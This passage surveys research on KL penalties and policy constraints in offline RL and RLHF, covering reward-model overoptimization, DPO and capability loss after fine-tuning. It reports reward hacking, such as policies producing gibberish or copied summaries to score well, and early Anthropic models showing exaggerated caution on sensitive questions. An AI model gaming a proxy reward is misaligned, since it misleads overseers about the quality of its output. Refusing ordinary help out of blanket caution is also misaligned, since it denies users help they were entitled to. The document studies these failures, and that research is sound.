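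Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried adding other regularizers to their agents. Some rewarded randomness, some penalized divergence from the sampling policy, and one penalized divergence from a fixed normal distribution over actions. None helped noticeably except on HalfCheetah, where the exact threshold hardly mattered. The researchers suggest that PPO's own limit makes additional KL penalties redundant. The fixed normal distribution is the closest thing in the study to a reference policy, but it contains no information about walking, so its results are weak evidence about penalties toward a trained language model.

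### Why untried actions look too good

In all these experiments, the algorithm could collect new data after every update. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead learn a policy from a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, such as records of past medical treatments. Researchers call whatever produced the data the behavior policy.

Q-learning, the usual way to estimate the value of actions from such records, goes wrong here. It sets the value of a recorded action to

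$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the recorded reward and $s'$ the state that followed. The maximum covers every possible next action, including those that nobody took. For these the network can only extrapolate, so some of its estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to select one that is too high. Suppose that ten untried actions are each worth 5 and that the estimates miss by a standard deviation of 4. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 11.2. An algorithm that relies on it will prefer an action worth 5 to a recorded action worth 10.

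The error can also compound. Suppose a machine always stays in the same state and earns 1 at every step, and the records contain only one action. With $\gamma=0.99$, that action's true value is 100. If the network's estimate for one untried action is always 1% higher than its estimate $Q$ for the recorded action, each update sets $Q$ to $1+0.99\times1.01\,Q$, and $Q$ settles at 10,000. If the untried action's estimate is 2% higher, $Q$ grows without limit.

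An agent that can act will usually correct such errors, because it tries the overrated action, receives less than it expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that this optimism can even be useful, because it leads the agent to explore. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction, and more records of the same kind don't help if the action is still missing from them.

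Restricting the maximum to recorded actions solves the problem. For the machine, the update becomes $1+0.99\,Q$, which settles at the correct value of 100.

### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues showed this failure in an experiment where two agents learned at the same time from the same growing set of data, both using DDPG, a standard algorithm for robot control. The only difference was that one agent's actions produced the data. The other agent, which never acted, did much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from a million recorded steps of an expert's behavior, but it soon began taking actions the expert wouldn't have taken, and its value estimates grew out of control.

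Their alternative, BCQ, trains an additional network to imitate the recorded actions. It draws candidate actions from that network, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the behavior policy on every task. When the demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, BCQ did much better than the demonstrator. But BCQ also favors the lower of two value estimates, so the comparison with DDPG doesn't isolate the effect of staying near the data.

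The same pattern appeared on Atari games in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), where existing algorithms trained on fixed data did worse than the behavior policy. A version of BCQ outperformed all of these algorithms.

Another approach changes the value estimates instead of constraining the policy. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which adds a penalty that lowers the value estimates of actions in general and raises those of actions recorded in the dataset. The penalty is meant to keep estimates below the true value, so that an untried action doesn't look attractive merely because its effects are unknown.

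The simplest method is also the most informative for an ablation. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an ordinary algorithm for robot control, and added one term to its objective. Their version, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximizes the average of

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

over the records, where $a$ is the recorded action and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the estimated value gets. The only other change was to normalize the descriptions of the states. Without the imitation term, TD3 performed poorly on everything except some of the datasets of random behavior.

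The table compares TD3+BC with CQL and with pure imitation, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. All three use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. Each score is an average over three simulated robots, on a scale where 0 matches random behavior and 100 matches an expert.

| Source of the data | Imitation | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 4.2 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
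| Half-trained policy | 26.0 | 46.3 | 74.0 |
| Everything recorded while training that policy | 20.9 | 28.8 | 33.3 |
| Half-trained policy and expert, mixed | 56.4 | 68.9 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 99.1 | 107.9 |
| All | 39.7 | 51.0 | 65.3 |

A policy kept near the data can still do better than the data's average. With data from a half-trained policy, TD3+BC scored almost three times as high as imitation. But the constraint can't make up for information missing from the data, and none of the three methods learned much from random data.

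Like the early comparisons between PPO and TRPO, these mix the effect of the constraint with the effect of minor code changes. Fujimoto and Gu reran CQL with its developers' code and got lower scores than the published ones. When they removed the minor code changes from CQL and from Fisher-BRC, a more elaborate method that scores about as well as TD3+BC, performance dropped sharply on many tasks. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later improved TD3+BC by adding small design choices from other work. The gap between TD3+BC and CQL therefore isn't good evidence about which constraint is better. The failure of TD3 without the imitation term is stronger evidence that some constraint is needed, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same.

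The constraint didn't make the policies reliable. Fujimoto and Gu ran each finished policy ten times and found that, for every offline method they tried, the worst run was often far below the average. Ordinary TD3, trained with fresh data, didn't have this problem. Results also depended on exactly when training stopped. Fujimoto and Gu see this as a reason to doubt that offline methods are ready for safety-critical uses.

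### How strong the constraint should be

TD3+BC performed equally well with its main setting at 2 or 3. It began to do worse on some tasks at 1, which favors imitation, and at 4, which favors the estimated values. Later work found that the best constraint strength varies with the data. According to *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the success of these constraints depends crucially on scaling them properly.

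Engineers normally choose settings by trying out the resulting policies, which they can't do in offline reinforcement learning. Fujimoto and Gu note that the papers on CQL and Fisher-BRC don't mention separate data for tuning, and they assume that the algorithms' developers made the code changes with the test datasets in mind. A benchmark can therefore make a constraint look better than it would be for someone who has only recorded data.

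The form of the constraint also matters. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts a limit on divergence from the behavior policy with a looser rule that only forbids actions outside the data. If the best action makes up 1% of the data, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of $\ln 100\approx4.6$ nats from the behavior policy. A tight KL limit excludes that policy, while the looser rule allows it. If the data contain no action close to the best one, both constraints exclude the best action. The paper proposes allowing actions in a neighborhood of those in the data and adjusting how cautious the constraint is at each data point.

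Other recent methods also try to reduce unnecessary caution. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) treats imitation, limits on divergence and bans on unrecorded actions as points on one scale, and adjusts the position during training with a Lagrange multiplier. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards from several successive recorded steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the behavior policy's true values and makes them less pessimistic. They report consistent gains on D4RL over single-step methods. These studies find that too much constraint wastes good data, but none identifies a single constraint strength that suits every dataset.

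### Short tasks and fresh data

The robot tests used small networks, often two layers of 64 units, and Andrychowicz and colleagues' tasks lasted at most 1,000 time steps. The TRPO bound requires smaller policy updates for longer tasks, so an update limit that works for a 1,000-step walking task may be too loose for a much longer one.

Offline constraints have a more basic limit, since their benefit depends on having no new data. Fujimoto and colleagues proved this for a simple form of BCQ in problems with finitely many states and actions. If the data eventually covers every action in every state often enough, the constraint no longer excludes any action, and the algorithm finds the best policy overall.

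The imitation term in TD3+BC keeps its weight as records accumulate, unlike the penalty in ridge regression, because the objective averages over the records. Suppose the recorded actions average 0, the best action is 1, and an action's value falls with the square of its distance from 1. With $\lambda=2.5$, the policy settles at $2.5/3.5\approx0.71$ and stays there even if the value estimates become perfect.

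*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the right amount of caution depends on what happens after training. If the policy is final, caution protects against actions whose value nobody can check, and it also suits high-stakes uses that require safety. If the policy will keep learning from experience, too much caution may suppress the behavior it needs to explore and correct itself. Staying close to trusted behavior improved the offline policies because they could not test alternatives, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that can run its own trials.

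## Experiments that compare proxy reward with true reward

In RLHF, a language model can keep writing new answers, but the reward model usually learns from a fixed set of human comparisons. The reward model therefore has the same problem as value estimates in offline reinforcement learning. Once the policy writes answers unlike the ones people compared, nothing corrects the reward model's mistakes. To measure the harm and test whether a KL penalty prevents it, researchers need a second measure of quality that the policy isn't trained on. Early experiments used human judges, and later ones mostly used large models instead.

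### From melodies to summaries

KL penalties were first used in fine-tuning to work with rewards that researchers didn't fully trust. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small network to predict the next note in 30,000 songs. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to passages that repeated one note too often. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the network to follow hand-written rules of composition, such as staying in key, and penalized divergence from the original network. The rules described good music incompletely, so the penalty was meant to preserve what the original network had learned from the songs.

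Excessive repetition fell to almost zero. For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained a network on the rules alone. The original network assigned an average probability of about 0.026 to the notes this one chose, and the researchers liken that to choosing at random among the 38 available actions. In 192 ratings, listeners preferred all three penalized versions to the original. They never heard the network trained on the rules alone, so the ratings don't show whether the penalty itself made the music better. The version that stayed closest to the original got the lowest ratings of the three.

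In a second task, the network wrote chemical formulas for drug-like molecules. It could earn reward with trivial molecules or long chains of carbon, so the researchers had to add rules against both. The network still tended to write simple, carbon-rich molecules, and a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because carbon was already very common in the original network's output.

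*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. In a preliminary test, the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive a passage sounded. Without a KL penalty, the model answered every prompt with gibberish such as "Love this ride instantly", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive.

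A bonus for randomness alone didn't stop the model from writing gibberish. A KL penalty combines such a bonus with a penalty for text to which the reference model assigns low probability, so this second part must keep the text readable.

Runs with the same penalty coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. Ziegler and colleagues therefore used a controller that adjusts the coefficient to keep the divergence near a target, which was 10 nats for positive continuations and 6 for vividly descriptive ones. The controller changes the coefficient by at most 2% per update, a limit it reaches when the divergence is 20% off target, so doubling the coefficient takes about 35 of the largest increases in a row. According to Lambert, engineers later returned to a small fixed coefficient or to none.

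With rewards learned from 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 to 88% of the time. Labelers also preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but the model was mostly copying. In its summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate.

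These runs had a KL penalty, but it was too weak to stop the copying. The original model opened 10.4% of its news summaries with the first three words of the article, and the trained model opened 77.6% that way. That change alone can add as little as about 1.25 nats of KL divergence. At the coefficient of 0.1 used for news, the penalty for 1.25 nats is 0.125 units of reward, where one unit is the standard deviation of the original model's scores. Because the original model already copied sometimes, the trained model could raise its reward by copying more and incur only a small penalty.

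A programming error by Ziegler and colleagues showed what a KL penalty does when the reward is completely wrong. The error reversed the reward but still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Without the KL penalty, the researchers would have expected incoherent text. The penalty kept the output fluent, which made it worse in this case.

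In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their labelers more closely. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The researchers collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of summaries and again penalized divergence from the starting model. People preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about 5 percentage points.

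Stiennon and colleagues also varied how hard they optimized against one reward model and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the reward model kept predicting improvement while human preference fell, until the model's predictions and human preference were negatively correlated. The medical example showed the same pattern, though here human judgments serve as the true reward. The experiment shows that optimization needs a limit, but it doesn't show that a KL penalty is the best way to set one.

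### A large reward model as the judge

Collecting enough human judgments to trace this rise and fall in detail would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained earlier on human comparisons. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, held back a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured the result with the gold model, whose score is by definition the true reward in this setup.

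They optimized in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it changes which answers come out, so it too has a KL divergence from the original model. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single answer, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, and

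$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, this is $2.773-0.938=1.835$ nats. For $n=60{,}000$, the most they tried, it is still only about 10 nats.

With $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gain in gold score over the original model:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d).$$

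The alphas and betas in both formulas are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. Each $\alpha$ describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and each $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimization then lowers it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}-2\beta_{\text{bon}}d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha_{\text{bon}}/2\beta_{\text{bon}}$, where the gain is $\alpha_{\text{bon}}^2/4\beta_{\text{bon}}$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d-\beta_{\text{RL}}$. It reaches zero at

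$$d=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},$$

and the gain there is $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ times that distance.

With invented constants of 0.6 for both alphas, 0.1 for $\beta_{\text{bon}}$ and 0.2 for $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, best-of-n peaks at $d=3$, or 9 nats, with a gain of 0.9. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d=7.4$, or about 55 nats, with a gain of about 1.5. Whatever the constants, the formulas predict that the gain falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

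Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve from data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold at very small divergences, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models and more training data both led to higher peak gold scores and less overoptimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The two policies peaked at almost the same divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

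Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, but it peaked at a higher gold score. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore doesn't determine how much optimization has taken place. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward, and a well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

### What the KL penalty changed

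Gao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty in RLHF prevents overoptimization and so produces a better model, as is popularly believed. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths, using 1.2 billion parameters for both the policy and the proxy reward model. At any given divergence from the original model, the gold score, which stood in for true reward, was the same with and without the penalty. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence. They conclude that the penalty's effect on true reward resembled that of early stopping.

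Limiting the policy's drift protected the true reward, compared with training past the peak. But an unpenalized run passed through the same peak, and stopping it there would have given an equally good model, as measured by gold score. The penalty's advantage is that the policy settles instead of drifting further, so nobody has to monitor the run to stop it in time. This requires the right coefficient, and finding it takes the same knowledge of true reward as deciding when to stop.

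The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and true reward. At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. This fits the penalized objective, which favors policies that gain more proxy reward per nat of divergence. An engineer who saw only the proxy score would have thought the penalized model was better. Because of this wider gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

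Policies trained without a KL penalty were still restricted, because every reinforcement-learning run used PPO. PPO's clipping slows the policy's movement away from its recent versions and so, indirectly, away from the original model. Gao and colleagues say they don't know why this indirect effect seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they mostly used default ones, so it can't be assumed to hold generally. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, a KL penalty improved policies that otherwise did worse than the reference policy, though given Gao's result, early stopping alone might have achieved some or all of that improvement.

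### Correcting the reward instead

If the reward model fails because it hasn't seen the kind of answers the policy now writes, people can label some of those answers. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve. Suppose training proceeds in $k$ rounds, each starting with a newly trained reward model and covering a distance of $d/k$. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

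$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=R_{\text{RL}}(d)+\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\ln k.$$

For a policy at $d=5$ with $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.2$, using four rounds instead of one would add about 1.4 to the true reward. According to the formula, using $k$ rounds also makes the peak true reward $k$ times as high and moves it to $k$ times the original $d$. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, so the gains can't grow without limit.

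Ziegler and colleagues found some evidence that collecting new labels during training helps. They compared two summarizers trained with the same total number of labels. One had a reward model that received new comparisons throughout training, and the other had a reward model that learned only from the original model's summaries. People preferred the summarizer trained with new comparisons for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. New labels made no difference in the simpler style tasks, and Ziegler and colleagues caution that results varied considerably between training runs.

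Another approach is to train several reward models and lower the reward for answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in a setup like Gao's in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One version uses the lowest score from any model. If three reward models score a fabricated medical citation 5, 4 and −2, its reward is −2. Another version takes the average score and subtracts a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

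These methods practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and improved the final result by up to 70%. With PPO, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These results held even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong.

This result favors KL penalties more than Gao's experiment does, but the two findings are compatible. A penalty that doesn't lower true reward can make training more reliable without raising the highest true reward it can reach. Unlike a KL penalty, the ensemble shows which answers the reward models score differently. It can't help where all the models make the same mistake. If they had all learned from labelers who liked copied sentences, for example, they would all have given copying high scores.

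### Training directly on preferences

Direct alignment methods don't use a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. This formula implies that an answer's reward is $\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ is again the penalty coefficient. The constant cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO adjusts the policy, which also serves as the reward model, until these implied rewards predict which answer people preferred.

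The penalty in DPO protects less than it appears to, because DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset and doesn't measure how the probabilities of other answers change. Suppose a preferred and a rejected answer each start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers them to 0.05 and 0.001. Their ratio rises from 1 to 50, so the policy predicts the human choice much better. But the preferred answer has become less likely, and a total probability of 0.149 has moved to answers that nobody compared.

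*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, even though they don't use a separate reward model. Quality deteriorated over a wide range of KL budgets, often before training had gone through the dataset once.

Fresh comparisons also helped in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three tasks, with a larger language model choosing between answers. After DPO training on a fixed dataset, the model's answers beat the starting model's in 75% of comparisons on average. When DPO training used new comparisons of the model's current answers, the average rose to 84%.

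They also compared SimPO, which uses no reference policy, with DPO, both on fixed data. SimPO did better on helpfulness (86% against 81%) but worse on harmlessness (68% against 78%). The two methods also differ in other ways, so the results don't isolate the value of the reference policy.

### Staying close to two policies at once

Most RLHF systems restrain the policy twice. A KL penalty holds it near the reference policy, and clipping limits each update's departure from the current one. He and colleagues argue that these restraints come into conflict as training moves away from the reference, because the policy must remain close to both. They replace them with a single weighted penalty. If $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $A$ the advantage and $w$ a weight between 0 and 1, the next policy maximizes

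$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[A]-\beta\Big(w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-w)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

Adding the logarithms in the two divergences shows that this equals one penalty toward a blend of the two policies, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,w}\,\pi_t^{\,1-w}$. The best next policy is therefore

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,w}\;\pi_t^{\,1-w}\;e^{A/\beta}.$$

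As the current policy improves, the blend moves with it. He and colleagues say this lets training reach good answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

The formula also gives the policy that training would reach if every update were exact. Setting $\pi_{t+1}=\pi_t$ gives $\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/(w\beta)}$, which is the best policy under an ordinary KL penalty toward the reference with coefficient $w\beta$. In the two-answer example with $\beta=4.55$ and $w=0.1$, the first update moves the probability of answer A only from 0.5 to 0.555, but repeated updates bring it to 0.9, the same policy as an ordinary penalty of 0.455. The second divergence works as a trust region that makes each update smaller, while $w\beta$ determines the final policy.

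So the method can't reach policies that a weaker ordinary penalty would exclude. Any advantage must come from a better-chosen pull toward the reference or a more reliable path. In the most direct test, He et al. added both divergences to PPO. On a helpfulness task, a language model judge preferred the result to ordinary PPO's in 58.5% of comparisons without PPO's clipping and 60.4% with it.

Their main algorithm, DAR, applies the same objective differently. It samples answers from the current policy and trains on them by imitation, giving more weight to answers that have a high advantage and are likely under the reference policy. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo chose each method's answers over the starting model's. RLOO, like GRPO, scores an answer by comparing it with other answers to the same prompt.

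| | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

Each figure is an average over three seeds at the method's best checkpoint, so the other methods benefited from early stopping. DAR's lead was large on summaries and negligible on harmlessness. It was also smaller when He and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions and used a reward model trained on human preferences. In that setting, DAR's answers beat the starting model's 54.2% of the time after correction for length, compared with 52.3% for RLOO and 50.5% for GRPO. Part of the advantage may come from imitation, because versions that applied the two divergences through ordinary reinforcement learning were less stable.

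He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward for a given KL divergence. This is weaker evidence because the model that supplied the rewards during training also scored these results, and Gao and colleagues had found that a higher proxy score at a given divergence does not necessarily mean a higher true score. Also, the divergence for DAR is the interpolated one, which is normally smaller than the divergence from the reference once the policy has moved away from it.

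Varying $w$ gave the clearest result for the dispute over constraints. With this reward, a weak pull toward the reference worked better than a strong one or none. Performance improved as the pull weakened, but with no pull the model wrote needlessly long answers, and 8% of them never ended.

### The limits of a synthetic judge

A synthetic judge can score thousands of policies by the same standard, which human labelers could not do at that scale. These scores are enough to show that a policy can score well under one reward model while its score under another falls, and to compare penalties at equal divergence. Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so the pattern isn't an artifact of using a synthetic judge.

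The gold model's mistakes, however, count as true reward. Gao and colleagues print a series of best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, a clear case of overoptimization. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water into its cavity, and it scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

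Such errors can bias the whole comparison. The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels and share its basic design, so they probably have some of the same weaknesses. If both overrate long answers, a policy that writes needlessly long ones will seem to improve on both scores, and the experiment will understate the harm. A judge trained on the ratings of Ziegler's labelers would likewise have given the copied summaries high scores.

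Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it measures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They also expected that none of their models would deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they warn that the fitted curves may not hold for systems that can.

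## Measurements of what fine-tuning damages

The experiments with proxy and true rewards measured only how well a model answered the kind of prompt used in training, so they don't show whether a model that learned to write better summaries became worse at translating French. Keeping a model close to its starting version might preserve such skills with little loss of reward. To find out, researchers test models on tasks that the reward doesn't cover, before and after fine-tuning.

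### InstructGPT's losses

InstructGPT is a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. To make it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by contractors, then applied RLHF with PPO on prompts from OpenAI's customers, with a KL penalty toward the imitating model. Labelers preferred the final version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but RLHF on its own had made the model worse at several standard tests. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models when each prompt included a few worked examples.

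| | GPT-3 | After imitation | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a passage implies a statement) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

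The last column shows the remedy. In each update, Ouyang and colleagues also trained the model to predict text from GPT-3's original training data. The objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}[\ln\pi(x)],$$

with $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the extra text. The remedy roughly doubled the time that RLHF took, though the whole run still used less than 2% of the computation spent on GPT-3 itself. It also worked less well without worked examples in the prompt. In that setting GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the RLHF model 13.1 and the model with pretraining text only 15.2.

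Ouyang and colleagues tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They gradually raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, with the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover at any value, and the reward fell sharply.

The likely reason is that the penalty only compares the two models' answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to GPT-3 on those prompts while changing how it handles a sentence from a French newspaper. Training on the pretraining text is also a form of regularization, but that text covers far more of what GPT-3 could do. It preserved skills because it applied to the kind of text in which those skills appear.

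The KL penalty did improve the answers themselves. Even when pretraining text was mixed into the training, human ratings were best at a $\beta$ of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. But the models all trained for the same number of episodes, and Gao's experiments suggest that an unpenalized run might have done as well if it had stopped earlier.

Staying close to the starting model also preserves its faults. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The smallest GPT-3 model answered 19% of them truthfully and informatively. RLHF raised this to 52%, but only to 29% when pretraining text was mixed into the training. At 175 billion parameters the difference was smaller: 25% for GPT-3, 75% after RLHF, and 69% after RLHF with pretraining text.

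### Larger models and smaller losses

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a different result. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without mixing in any pretraining text. The small models' average score on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion fell. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before when the prompt contained only the question, and about the same as before when it also contained worked examples. RLHF also made models that had already trained on code better at programming.

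Bai and colleagues called these gains "alignment bonuses". The gains disappeared once the prompt included examples, which suggests that RLHF had mostly taught the models what kind of answer was expected, something examples can also convey. The experiment may also have favored the large models. The human feedback concerned answers written by models with 52 billion parameters, so it suited models of that size best, and the format of the multiple-choice questions tended to raise large models' scores and lower small ones'.

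Size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT had 175 billion parameters and its scores on some benchmarks still fell. On HellaSwag, RLHF without pretraining text lowered GPT-3's score but raised those of Anthropic's larger models. The two training procedures differed in several ways. For example, InstructGPT's training began with a round of imitation, which on its own lowered the HellaSwag score by five points.

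Benchmarks like these also miss some kinds of damage. A model can become overly cautious, and so much less useful, without scoring lower on a multiple-choice test. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's models responded to any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated caution, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed it by training on more prompts that called for help.

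### When the rules change

Later studies compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model on two tasks and then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to use the values of four cards to write an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The table shows the percentages of card games won and navigation steps that were correct under the new rules.

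| | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% may not show that supervised fine-tuning destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had, as Lambert concludes. A model that kept answering "north" because of its training would fail nearly every step even if it could still work out the route. The experiment also tests new rules within a task, not whether the model forgets unrelated skills. Reinforcement learning needed an initial round of supervised fine-tuning to make the model produce answers in a stable format.

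The choice of examples may account for part of the gap. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close it by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. It also cites earlier findings that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, which rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot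 on opening and closing drawers.

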